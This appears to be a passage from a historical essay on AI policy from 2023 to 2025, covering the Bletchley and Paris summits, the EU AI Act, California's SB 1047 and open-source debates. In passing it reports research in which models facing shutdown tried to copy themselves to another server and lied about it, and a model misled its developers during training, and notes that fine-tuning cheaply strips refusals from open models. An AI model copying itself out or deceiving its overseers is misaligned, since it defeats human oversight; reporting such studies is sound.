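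Some academic criticism exaggerated how remote the summit's concerns were. Two weeks after the summit, a contributor to Crooked Timber wrote that its idea of safety looked to dangers "hundreds of years from now". Bengio estimated that superhuman AI was 5–20 years away, and governments at Bletchley were planning to test models due in 2024. Delegates were also less alarmed than this criticism suggests. Frank reports that participants in the discussion of loss of control described current systems as relatively easy to control and not an existential risk.

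Other critics of the focus on extinction did not share the unions' aims. *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, attracted more than 1,300 signatures. It said AI would improve every area of life if its creators shared professional and technical standards. The philosopher John Tasioulas, writing in Hüsch's collection, wanted governments to deal with threats to life on a massive scale and put treaties on military AI first, but the summit barely discussed military AI. Depending on which critic it listened to, the government could have replaced talk of extinction with more optimism, more protection for workers or limits on weapons.

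### Kamala Harris's speech

While ministers met at Bletchley on 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said people often call existential threats. She called these dangers profound and said they demanded global action. She then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

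Harris used "existential" in a new sense, to describe anything that could ruin a person's life. Used this way, the word no longer helps a government compare a disaster for one family with a disaster for everyone, but Harris wasn't trying to rank them. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats against individuals and communities.

Harris's remarks gave the ethics critics much of what they wanted but rejected part of their argument. She said the threats were "without question" profound, while the open letter's signatories saw speculation about remote risks. However, all her examples were of misuse, and she left out loss of control. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) cited Politico's observation that her remarks echoed the concerns of civil-society groups, and Frank called her remarks a more diplomatic version of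 the sceptics' criticism.

Her policies were closer to Sunak's than her rhetoric was. She announced a US AI Safety Institute to write standards for testing models, and said developers would have to give the government their safety test results. She differed from Sunak on regulation, calling the companies' voluntary commitments only an initial step and urging legislation. She said that without strong oversight, some firms would put profit before people's wellbeing.

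### What the Declaration conceded

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". Its strongest warning is that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The countries attributed substantial risks to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't say how likely a catastrophe was, and a government could have agreed to the whole declaration while believing that human extinction was impossible.

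In the Declaration, the countries acknowledged that AI poses significant risks in daily life before they discussed frontier AI. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among the issues needing attention, and called all of them "critically important". The table compares the open letter's main complaints with the closest wording in the Declaration.

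| Complaint in the open letter | Closest wording in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Algorithms that fire people | Risks in areas including employment; "appropriate human oversight" |
| Unfair profiling for loans | "Fairness" and "bias mitigation" |
| Biometric surveillance and predictive policing | "Human rights" and "privacy"; no mention of surveillance or police |
| Artists and small businesses losing out to big tech companies | None |
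| No equal seat for workers and affected communities | A role for "civil society"; no mention of workers or unions |

Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who had criticised the emphasis on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the breadth of the text, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. His reaction was reasonable if he was looking at the list of risks, but the promises that follow it are much narrower. The countries welcomed work that others were doing on present harms, while for frontier risks they set themselves an agenda of shared science, safety testing and risk-based policies, and resolved to support an international research network.

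Even the promises about frontier AI were loose. Countries would cooperate "as appropriate", their approaches could differ according to national circumstances, and they only encouraged developers to be transparent. They also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that any government wary of strict rules could later quote.

### How far the critics had been answered

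The discussions at Bletchley were broader than the critics had feared. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Participants also discussed market concentration, so Neff's prediction was too pessimistic, although the discussion led only to encouragement to keep talking. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, read the accounts of the first day's roundtables as a strong argument for regulation in the UK, which Sunak was in no hurry to introduce.

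By 2 November, Sunak was describing the summit more broadly, claiming in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that participants had analysed the evidence on everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. This was true in that one of the four roundtables on risks had covered AI's effects on society. He had also promised in October that the new institute would study social harms, but the £100 million taskforce he praised in the same speech concentrated on public safety and global security.

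The critics had therefore won recognition for present harms, but no programme to reduce them. A few research and advocacy groups had seats at the summit, but the unions had none. It is also unclear how much of the recognition was due to the critics. The open letter appeared only two days before governments agreed the Declaration, so it probably came too late to change a text that 28 countries and the European Union had to accept. Complaints about the narrow scope had begun in September and could have had more effect, but governments including those of Brazil and Kenya had their own reasons to want development and inclusion in the text. None of this had yet weakened the Bletchley agenda. The UK got its scientific report, its testing institute and two further summits. Harris, the most prominent politician to take up the critics' language, used the same speech to announce a similar institute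 in the United States.

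## Open-source advocates and the fight over model rules, 2023 to 2024

The companies that joined the Bletchley process made only voluntary promises. Between the summit and September 2024, legislators in the European Union and California tried to write binding rules for the most capable models, and open-source advocates resisted both attempts. Unlike Andreessen, many of them wanted AI regulated, but they feared that no one who gives a model away could follow rules designed for a company such as OpenAI.

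### Why open release is hard to regulate

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it, block a customer, and repair or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these powers if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because people copy them to their own machines. If somebody later discovers that the model can help design a pathogen, the company can delete only its own copy. It therefore has to find every serious danger before release, which is much harder than fixing problems as they appear.

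Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its weights through further training on extra data. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove the refusals. In 2023, safety researchers spent less than $200 doing this to a version of Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. Users also find prompts that get past the safeguards of closed models, and a thief could steal the weights, but the company can often fix a weakness once it notices.

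Legislators then have to decide who answers for a modified model. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a bill analysis by staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows how hard this is. The draft bill made the original developer responsible for later versions until somebody had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, which is one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. A great many harmful modifications would fit within the limit, and the staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of them all.

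### The case for openness

Open-source advocates argue that outside scrutiny makes AI safer. Anyone can examine a model whose weights are public without asking permission, while the developer of a closed model decides who else can examine it. The UK's institute had found that promised access to closed models could be slow to arrive. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued in *A Third Way on AI* (2023) that governments and public-interest groups could use open models to find bias and security flaws.

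Open weights give ethics critics only part of what they wanted, which was for companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its training data, so outsiders could test the model for prejudice but could not trace it to its source.

The economic argument is that a start-up or university can build on a free model instead of paying millions to train one. Mozilla feared that licences for large models would prevent this, and quoted the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expected licensing to "increase concentration" and perhaps worsen the risks. A large company can pay lawyers to obtain a licence, but a volunteer project has no revenue for this. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* compares the worry about open models to politicians' old worry that encryption would help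 malicious people. The comparison is only partly useful, because encryption protects everyone who uses it, while a model that helped design pathogens would not automatically protect anyone from them.

Some ethics critics doubted that open models would spread power. In August 2023, David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that training a model still requires data and computing power that few companies have, and that a big company can benefit from giving a model away if outsiders improve it for free and adopt its tools. Mozilla conceded that open source can help consolidate power when done badly.

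### LeCun and Ng on regulatory capture

Just before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He expected people to get most of their information through AI systems, which would give those companies enormous influence over culture and politics. At about the same time, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were spreading fear of extinction to obtain regulation that would damage it.

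Andreessen had made a similar charge in June, but LeCun and Ng explained more clearly how the companies would gain. Free models compete with the product OpenAI sells, and limits on releasing weights would hurt the free models while leaving OpenAI's product on the market. This explains why a company might exaggerate the danger, but not why independent academics shared the fear or why Hinton still did after leaving Google. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it earned its money from advertising and could afford to give away models that its rivals had to sell.

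If the argument is right, the leading closed-model companies should support laws that make open release harder. They had a chance to do so in California the following year.

### Who signed Mozilla's statement

On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which people from several camps had signed. It accepts that malicious people can abuse open models, but says that the same is true of proprietary ones. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power.

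The statement has 1,821 signatures. The 82 names that Mozilla displays first include some of the best-known ethics critics: Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, and the researchers Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane. The 82 also include LeCun, his Meta colleague Joelle Pineau, Ng, Mistral AI chief executive Arthur Mensch, and Anjney Midha of a16z, the investment firm whose co-founder had put "tech ethics" on a list of enemies two weeks earlier. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, also signed. Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell are not among the 82.

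Ethics critics, company scientists, investors and a government minister signed the same text, but it committed them to very little. The signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and they don't endorse or oppose any particular law. Buolamwini could read the call for public scrutiny as support for audits of commercial systems, while Midha could read the warning about regulation as a reason to leave start-ups alone. The extinction statement had also gathered a mixed group of signatories by committing them to little.

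Some of the statement's reasoning is also hasty. Open and closed models can both be abused without being equally dangerous. The signatories say history shows that public access makes technology safer. This is often true of software, because outsiders find flaws and users install the fixes, but someone who wants to misuse a model will not install a fix.

The statement still helped make openness a respectable position on safety, distinct from hostility to regulation. Anne Bouverot, another signatory, later organised the Paris summit as the French president's envoy. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), a meeting on openness and safety that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024 was an official event in the run-up to that summit.

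### Foundation models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly regulated uses of AI. It would have set strict rules for programs that sorted job applications, for example, but not for those that recommended films. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt for many purposes.

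Ethics critics wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023, Kak, Gebru and several colleagues, including one from Mozilla, argued that a flaw in such a model can pass into every product built on it, and that a small business that buys access cannot inspect the model to correct the flaw. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the Act to cover these models, although it and the ethics critics had quarrelled over the pause letter.

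Negotiators had made progress on a tiered system, with stricter rules for more powerful models, when Germany, France and Italy turned against it in November. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a U-turn that could jeopardise the entire Act and attributed it to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the three governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models in a joint paper and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being.

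The proposal was mild, despite the word "mandatory". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the codes would bind the companies that signed up to them, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. That would have met some of the ethics critics' demands for disclosure, but without the enforcement they wanted.

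The governments' main argument, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, was that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. This argument works well for hiring software, because the same model may be harmless when used to write poems, but it works badly for bioweapons. Nobody puts a bioweapon assistant on the market for regulators to inspect, so if the law ignores the model, they may have nothing to regulate before someone commits the crime.

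Mistral, a Paris company only a few months old, was at the centre of the dispute. It had released its first model in September as a free download. Mensch argued publicly that the Act should return to product safety and not regulate models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, pressed its own government in the same direction. Mensch's colleague Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022 and, like Mensch and Barrot, signed Mozilla's statement. These connections make it plausible that Mistral influenced French policy, though the French government wanted a national rival to OpenAI and so had reason to protect the company anyway.

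On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a "historic failure". The final agreement in December kept them in. It required all developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, and set further rules on testing, security and serious incidents for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of open models were exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models crossed that threshold. The three governments had therefore won concessions but failed to replace the law with codes of conduct.

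In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not release. Mistral's change of business plan did not refute the case for open models, but politicians who had weakened rules to protect an open, independent European developer now had a partly closed one with an American partner.

### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047 came closest to making the Bletchley agenda enforceable in the United States. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models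 of the time had used about a tenth of that computation.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general would have enforced the law.

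These duties closely resembled the promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul that May. A supporter of the bill complained in CalMatters (2024) that Google and Meta had made grand safety promises on the world stage and were now lobbying against a bill that would turn those promises into law.

Critics often described SB 1047 as a law against science fiction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of research on existential risk, call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist" and quote a line from the Assembly committee's analysis about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The analysis also mentions human extinction. The bill's own definition of critical harm is much more modest. Two of its three main examples concern weapons and cyberattacks, and the third covers an AI system that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime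 if a person did it.

### How the open-source objections changed the bill

Wiener changed the text several times to meet the objections of open-source developers. The table compares earlier versions with the final one.

| Objection | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rule out every future misuse | Developers could avoid many duties only if they could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, allowing for later modifications | Developers must take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks |
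| Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy | A complicated shutdown rule with an unclear exception for open licences | Developers must be able to shut down only the copies they control |
| A developer should not answer for someone else's model | Responsibility passes on after fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original computation | Responsibility passes on after large-scale fine-tuning that costs over $10 million |

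The standard in the first row comes from the April version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed. Developers of powerful open models would have found it almost impossible to meet, because no developer can foresee every modification. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener presented the $10 million threshold and the limit on shutdown duties as responses to the open-source community.

The Assembly committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. That was true, but the final bill still required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, and it prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a modified version would cause a critical harm. A company with a very dangerous model might have been able to offer it through a website with good safeguards but not to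 publish its weights. Open-source advocates would oppose the law because of this restriction, which safety advocates would regard as the law's purpose.

### Who fought over SB 1047

Mozilla asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider alternatives to the bill, which it said would harm the open-source community and make AI "less safe — not more". It feared that an industry already dominated by a few companies would become more concentrated. It also objected that the new state board overseeing the computing threshold would not have to raise it as AI proved safe. The June version, however, required regulators to update the threshold every year in line with scientific evidence. The final text also kept the $100 million minimum, so regulators could not have extended the duties to cheaper models.

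The AI Alliance, a group of developers and companies founded by Meta and IBM, called some of the bill's requirements technically infeasible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, and more than 130 start-up founders warned that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Wiener replied that the cost thresholds would exempt most start-ups. Even an exempt start-up could suffer, however, if it built on Meta's free models and Meta stopped publishing them.

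Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go in a blender or a guided bomb, and said that the law should regulate the bomb. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* pointed out that AI developers already had a duty to take reasonable care under ordinary liability law. Ng's comparison suits some models better than others. A motor adds little to a bomb-maker's knowledge, whereas a capable model might teach a novice how to build a weapon. The bill counted a catastrophe as a critical harm only if a model had caused or "materially enabled" it.

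The table shows where the main participants stood. The registered positions date from the Assembly committee's hearing in June 2024, and the others from the following months.

| Position | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Support | Center for AI Safety, Bengio, Hinton, Elon Musk, several unions, and Anthropic after amendments |
| Support if amended | Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy |
| Oppose | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z, Y Combinator, Mozilla, the California Chamber of Commerce |
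| No registered position in June | AI Now Institute, DAIR, Algorithmic Justice League |

The best-known ethics organisations did not formally oppose or back the bill. Small organisations often have no staff to follow state legislation, so their absence is weak evidence of what they thought. But the bill contained little on bias, surveillance or labour exploitation, and California was considering separate bills on several present harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which both campaign against surveillance, gave the bill conditional support.

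Groups with a direct interest in present harms were more willing to take sides. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the sponsors' list of the bill's supporters, which included service workers' unions, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 180 artists and the National Organization for Women. British trade unionists had called Bletchley's concern with remote risks a missed opportunity, but Californian unions saw no conflict between protecting jobs and supporting a bill about catastrophes. The list contradicts Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which claimed that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill.

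Opinion among workers in the industry did not follow their employers' positions. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that workers at leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, while Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z had registered lobbyists working on it.

In mid-August, none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047 (The Nation, 2024), which counted against LeCun and Ng's theory. Opponents had portrayed the bill as a gift to large companies, and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, said it would entrench the biggest developers. After OpenAI came out against the bill, a supporter asked on the forum LessWrong, in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, whether people who had accused the bill of handing OpenAI a monopoly wanted to take that back.

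The regulatory capture argument could still be partly defended. OpenAI argued that national security rules belonged at the federal level, and a company could welcome a federal licence while opposing a state law that exposed it to lawsuits. Anthropic, which did not release its models' weights, became more supportive of the bill after Wiener accepted several of its amendments. The affair does not rule out every attempt at capture, but it does show that most of the companies supposedly behind the fear tried to stop a concrete bill on catastrophic risk.

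### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection is that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

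The point about smaller models is reasonable, but it supports a broader law at least as well as it supports a veto, which left models of every size outside the bill's rules. The complaint about context is closer to the ethics critics' approach, since a small program that decides who gets healthcare can harm ordinary people more than a huge one that writes emails. But it applies poorly to the harms in SB 1047, because a model that could help make a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting where the public can use it.

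Newsom did not mention open source in his message, so it gives no direct evidence that Mozilla, a16z and the start-up founders influenced him, though they may have. Their influence is much clearer in the amendments, several of which addressed their objections before the bill reached him. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

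A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It concentrates on making large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, rather than on preventing dangerous releases. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted while considering the bill that, unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

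### How much risk open models add

By the spring of 2024, open-source advocates had a more careful argument than "all technology can be abused". Mozilla (2024) describes a letter it sent to the US Commerce Department with the Center for Democracy and Technology and nearly 50 signatories. They urged officials to consider the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk these models add beyond what people can already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. By this reasoning, withholding a chatbot's weights doesn't protect anyone if the chatbot is only repeating instructions from a library book.

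California lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning. The final text of SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The evidence at the time mostly favoured the open-source side on weapons. The letter relied on research from Stanford and Princeton, which had found too little evidence to establish how much risk open models added. In a RAND experiment published in January 2024, teams planning a biological attack with a language model did no better than teams with only the internet. In July, the Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep monitoring them.

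The evidence of harm from sexual images was stronger. People were already adapting open image models to make fake pornography of real women and sexual abuse images of children, and the developers could not withdraw the models. Ethics critics wanted governments to tackle present harms like this one, so openness is a harder question for them than Mozilla's statement suggests.

The findings on weapons covered models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to later ones. OpenAI ran a more direct test before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. This was the comparison open-source advocates had asked for, although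 OpenAI was testing its own product.

In 2026 the question is still open. The second International AI Safety Report, published that February under Bengio's leadership, recognises that open models benefit research and people with few resources, but repeats that nobody can recall these models and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Testing each release against the models already available also has a weakness, because if every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

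## France and the United States turn against the framing, 2024 to February 2025

The second summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted in Seoul in May 2024, no longer had the word "safety" in its name. The hosts made innovation and inclusion core themes, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024). Innovation appealed to governments that feared falling behind, and inclusion appealed to poorer countries and to campaigners who had called Bletchley a closed-door event.

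The extra themes did the safety agenda little harm at Seoul. Sixteen companies made their promises about frontier models there, and governments went further than they had at Bletchley. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes a passage in which governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before France hosted the next summit. A summit could therefore add the critics' subjects to its programme and keep catastrophic risk on it, but France chose not to do both.

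### The French commission

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a government-appointed commission on AI delivered its report to President Emmanuel Macron. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist, and Anne Bouverot, who had signed Mozilla's statement on openness. Its members included Yann LeCun, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the former digital minister Cédric O, so three prominent opponents of strict rules for open models were advising the French government on AI's risks.

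According to Pouget's summary of their report, the commissioners largely dismissed catastrophic risks from frontier AI as hype. They called existential risk hypothetical and argued that it should not drive policy. They also suggested that such risks served to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the companies already dominating it. LeCun and Andrew Ng had said much the same in late 2023. But most of the dominant companies were American, so in a French report this became an argument about American domination.

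As an example, the commissioners cited President Biden's executive order, which required American providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models. The commissioners called this an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget remarks that they seemed unimpressed by the reporting duties that Washington had also imposed on its own companies. Those duties weaken the charge but don't make it absurd, because a government that is told about every large foreign training run learns something about its competitors, whatever its motives. However, the example doesn't show that the dangerous models are imaginary.

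The commissioners emphasised concentrated power over AI systems, disruption of work, and the erasure of languages and cultures, rather than existential risk. Gebru and her co-authors had also complained about concentrated power in 2023, and unions had similar concerns about work. Pouget thought a message of openness would appeal to other countries, since many worried most about missing out on AI. He also warned that France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions, and that denying the risks would not be enough. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU's AI Act would soon oblige it to help regulate misuse and loss of control.

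### A summit about action

Macron appointed Bouverot as his special envoy to prepare the summit. She had a doctorate in AI and had led the mobile phone industry's global association before running Morpho, a company that sold facial recognition. She had also co-founded a foundation for responsible AI. Ethics critics may have disliked her work at Morpho, but her plans for the summit included much of what they had asked for at Bletchley.

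About 150 representatives had attended the Bletchley summit. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, drew participants from more than 100 countries. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* compares it to the UN's annual climate conferences. The organisers reported in their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they had involved more than 700 people and organisations in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil-society bodies.

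The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, became part of "trust". Sessions ran in parallel, so ministers interested in work or culture could attend both days in Paris without hearing about risks such as bioweapons. "Action" in the summit's new name meant adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than risk management.

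The organisers left loss of control off the agenda. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot told an interviewer before the summit. She said that the UK had held its summit during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that the world's conversation had since moved on. The organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in their press kit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in his RUSI commentary that delegates at the summit heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

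Bouverot's claim about evidence was too strong. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to a new server. They failed, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked what they had done. That month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research also showed a version of Claude strategically misleading its developers during training.

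These experiments used artificial situations, and nobody had shown that a model could escape a competent company. If Bouverot meant that, she was right. But governments at Bletchley had worried about future systems, and the tests were early evidence of how such systems might behave. Marc Andreessen had demanded this kind of evidence in 2023, when he asked safety advocates for a testable hypothesis.

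Her better argument was that she wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". The obvious source for that consensus was the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published in January with the backing of 30 countries. The report covers loss of control and records wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. That disagreement is a reason to treat the risk as unproven, but not to leave it out of the programme. Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a grave danger before scientists have settled how real it is.

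Environmental policy relies on that principle too, and the hosts were much more willing to worry about the environment. Bouverot said in her opening speech that AI could help limit climate change but that its own growth was not sustainable. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had opened *Stochastic Parrots* with the same concern four years earlier. Bouverot's plans included a coalition for sustainable AI that would agree on standard measures of AI's environmental impact. Its members included Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face. Sasha Luccioni, who studies the subject at Hugging Face, hoped that the coalition would make companies more open. AI firms often do not publish how long they trained a model, and data centres do not publish how much energy its chips used, so "nobody has all of the numbers". Climate Action reports that the head of the International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect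 some of them.

The hosts in Paris were arranging to measure AI's electricity use while celebrating investments that would greatly increase it. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a plan for €200 billion across Europe.

### Alondra Nelson at the Élysée

Some people who put present harms first were now involved in planning the Paris summit. Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who had attended Bletchley, sat on its steering committee. As acting head of the White House science office under Biden, she had led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles to protect people from discriminatory or unsafe automated systems. On 10 February she spoke at Macron's dinner at the Élysée Palace, where the guests included heads of state, company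 chiefs and the new US vice-president, JD Vance.

Nelson (2025), in *Three Fallacies*, argued against three common beliefs about AI. The first is that AI's purpose is efficiency and scale, which Nelson considered only things it can do. The second is that countries must trade safety for progress, or rights for innovation. She answered that environmental standards had given carmakers a reason to develop the catalytic converter, and that aviation rules had produced safer aircraft. The third is that AI's benefits will arrive by themselves. Nelson said governments and civil society would have to work for them, with the "meaningful involvement" of the people whose lives AI could change.

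The third point is the most telling, because Andreessen's case for speed depends on the benefits being more or less automatic. Her examples for the second point show that good rules can prompt invention, but not that there is never a trade-off. An accelerationist could cite rules that raised costs and prompted no invention.

Nelson named discrimination, threats to security and damage to social cohesion as the dangers of AI, and did not mention extinction. But she also praised research on aligning AI with human values, which the ethics critics had not done in their reply to the pause letter.

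A seat on the committee and a speech at the president's dinner were much more than the unions had got from Rishi Sunak. It is harder to identify a decision that Nelson changed. The signatories of the summit's statement called for "human-centric" AI, but many governments had already done so. The morning after the dinner, Vance, who had attended, argued for nearly the opposite of what Nelson had said there.

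### Vance's speech

Vance told the summit that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He made four points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American policy would favour workers. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

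In a speech of about 15 minutes, Vance objected mostly to the drawbacks of caution and to who profits from it. Critics from several camps had already made similar objections. He did not argue that the risks were small, and he never discussed biological weapons or loss of control.

| Vance's argument | Who had argued something similar | How Vance used it |
|---|---|---|
| Big companies ask for safety rules to protect their position | Andreessen, LeCun and Ng | As a reason to suspect requests for safety regulation |
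| Regulation would crush start-ups and students | Y Combinator and start-up founders | Against EU privacy and content rules too |
| A few giant firms could control what people think | LeCun | As a warning about censorship |
| Attempts to make AI fair impose an ideology | Andreessen | To promise AI without "ideological bias" |
| Workers need a "seat at the table" | British unions, in their letter to Sunak | To promise American workers a say in federal policy |

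Vance's argument about big companies was the most important for safety policy. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often the firms that already led the market, and that when such a firm asks for a safety rule, governments should ask whom the rule would benefit. That is sound advice, but his claim about who wanted regulation was out of date. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 less than a year earlier, and Sam Altman had begun to play down the dangers. Vance also did not examine whether any particular safety rule would help the leading firms.

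Vance meant something different by "bias" than most ethics critics do. They use the word mainly for systems that treat people unfairly, such as the healthcare algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Vance used it for systems that distort the facts to suit progressive opinion, and his examples were image generators that had shown George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. An AI system can have both faults. Within months, ethics critics had to deal with Vance's meaning in Washington. His promise to keep AI free of ideological bias is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of regulation, because somebody has to decide which answers are ideological.

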